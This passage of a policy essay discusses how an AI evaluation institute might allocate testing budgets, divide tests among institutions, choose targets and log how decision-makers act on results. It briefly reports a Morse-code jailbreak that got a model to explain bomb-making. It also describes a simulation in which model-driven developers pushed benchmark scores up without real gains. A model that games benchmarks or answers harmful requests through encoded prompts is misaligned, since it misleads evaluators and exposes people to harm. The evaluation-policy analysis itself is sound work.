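Cheap screening tests suit A better than B. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026), which grew out of workshops at the EU's AI Office, recommends testing in tiers from cheap to expensive, as UK AISI's early plan did. One of its examples, HonestCyberEval, gives a model the pieces of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help probably can't attack real software, which is the result a developer hopes for. Success is weak evidence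 of danger, so it won't persuade B, but the institute can use it to decide whether B's three-week study is worth starting.

### Who should run which test

The institute can also stretch its budget by leaving some tests to others. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose two steps for deciding who should build a test. The first is to identify who is able to build it, given their expertise, security clearance, access to the model and money. The second is to compare those candidates by how fast they would be, whether they are independent enough given how serious the danger is, and whether a public body could check the work of anyone with a conflict of interest.

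On this basis, they would have government institutes build tests of detailed bioweapons instructions, which may require classified information and deep access to the model. For uplift studies that use public information, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. They would do the same for hacking tests that need only ordinary access to a model.

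These criteria concern who develops a test, but they also help decide who runs it. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that the two jobs overlap, because testers often have to work out the best elicitation on the model itself. A small institute could keep the tests that need secrets or unreleased models without safeguards. Developers could do routine screening and hand over the logs. Insurers and buyers could pay for tests of everyday work, since they get most of the benefit.

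The memo's advice on hacking dates from January 2025 and needs an exception. Testing whether a model can cross a whole company network now requires an expensive cyber range and knowledge of how real attackers operate, so governments should probably do more of this testing than the memo suggests.

Institutes can also share work with one another. Britain, Singapore and Japan led a joint exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The logical next step is for each institute to specialise, although some duplication is worth paying for when the reader is like B, as in the earlier example of the legislator with two independent tests.

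### Choosing targets by their consequences

An institute still has to decide which abilities to test. *AI Security Priorities*, the research agenda from July 2026, proposes ranking tests by their consequences and describes how to work those consequences out. Researchers would identify which missing abilities currently hold attackers back and trace how past attacks led from a technique to harm. They would then model what a new ability would probably lead to, and use the models to set policy triggers and decide which tests matter most.

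One of the agenda's examples is the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which a leaked hacking technique caused disruption around the world partly because of North Korea's aims, how the British health service had set up its computers, and the maturity of Bitcoin. A score for the technique alone would not have measured any of these factors. If criminals today can easily get into hospital networks but struggle to reach the backups, an institute would learn more from testing the ability to reach backups than from testing the ability to break in again.

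This is a sensible way to choose between two hacking tests. It is less reliable for choosing between a hacking test and a biology test, because there are many past cyberattacks to learn from and very few biological attacks. The experts behind the agenda ranked this work eighth for cost-effectiveness but left it out of their top ten for importance.

The choice of tests may also change what developers build. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmark scores become a better guide to customer satisfaction when the tester keeps the questions and their weights private. They simulated six developers, a tester, a regulator, funders, the press and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. With language models making the developers' decisions, the gap between scores and satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and grew on the other three, which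 covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions.

The public version of the clinical benchmark mostly measured knowledge, while the private version gave more credit for general reasoning, which developers had been working on. Scores went up although the models were no more useful to clinicians. An institute that replaces a public test with a private one should therefore check that both measure the same skills.

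The simulation can't show how common this problem is. The researchers set by hand which skills each benchmark measures and how its private version differs. When they started with different benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never grew in runs where developers followed fixed rules. The simulation also leaves out developers' own release tests, buyers' trials and the regulatory approval required before a product is sold, which are the decisions an institute would most like to inform. Dave and colleagues say it "predicts no real market". Researchers can use it to find questions to study on real leaderboards, but it is a poor basis for dividing a budget.

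### The case for testing without a decision in mind

An institute that tested only what today's decision-makers could use would miss dangers that nobody has thought of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a model that consistently explained how to build bombs when asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the model's release. A minister or an insurer would be unlikely to request that test.

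Readers can also gain powers later. In 2024, a calculation would have given evidence for the EU's AI Office almost no value, because the office couldn't enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. But a regulator may need results for older models to show how much more dangerous a new one is, and by then the developer may have withdrawn the older models.

A more political objection is that the budget will go to whichever reader is most ready to act. A developer with a launch date and a cheap safeguard will nearly always look like a better choice than a group of rural hospitals with no security staff. The institute could end up running release tests that the developer would otherwise have paid for. It can reduce this bias by counting the harm to everyone a decision affects, not just the reader's own losses, and by charging developers for tests that mainly serve them.

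These objections justify reserving some of the budget for exploration, but not giving up on the calculation. If a week of exploration has a 1 in 50 chance of revealing a danger early enough to prevent 100 units of harm, it is worth 2 units, as much as A's second week. If the chance is 1 in 500, it is worth only 0.2. Nobody can estimate this probability well, so a fixed share of the budget, perhaps 15–20%, is easier to defend than a calculated one.

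The testers should choose how to use the reserve, and readers with urgent requests shouldn't be able to borrow from it, because there will always be an urgent request. One suitable method, which the AI Security Institute described in an early account of its work, is for experts to give a model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far it gets. They usually try each scenario only once, so a surprising result needs a proper test before it can serve as evidence for a regulator. Part of the reserve could fund outside groups. Thurnherr and colleagues expect such groups to experiment less if governments are too specific about the tests they want.

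### A log of what readers did

All these calculations assume that readers will act on a result that crosses their threshold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that other priorities may override even accurate results. An institute can find out how often this happens by keeping a log of who received each result, what they could have done and what they did. Three entries might look like this:

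| Result | Who received it | What they could have done | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift study of Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic's leadership | Release the model as it was, add protections or delay | Released it with added protections |
| UK AISI's first trends report, December 2025 | British ministers | Bring forward spending on defences | Unclear from public documents |
| OpenAI's models solving Zero Energy, December 2026 | National Cyber Security Centre | Warn organisations or change its advice | Urged them to patch within hours and expose less to the internet |

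The log should also record what each reader planned to do before seeing the result, and which result would have changed the plan. Without this, nobody can tell whether the National Cyber Security Centre would have given the same advice that month anyway. These entries also keep people from unfairly assuming that a reader who didn't change plans ignored the result. A developer that launches as planned after a reassuring test has used the test properly, provided that a bad result would have stopped the launch.

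Over time, the log would improve the estimates behind the budget. Suppose it shows that B acted on only one of the last four results that crossed its threshold. The three weeks of testing for B are then worth about 9 × 1/4, or 2.25, which is below the 2.5 needed to justify them. The institute would do slightly better to spend the whole budget on A. Four cases are too few to abandon a reader, but they are a good reason to ask B why it didn't act on the other three. If B lacked the money or the legal power to act, another test won't help.

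Some entries, especially those about security agencies, would have to stay secret at first. The institute could publish them after a fixed delay and let a parliamentary committee or a public auditor read the full log in the meantime. Readers may dislike having their inaction on record, and some might refuse to take part. The institute can withhold private results from those who refuse, though it should still warn anyone in immediate danger.
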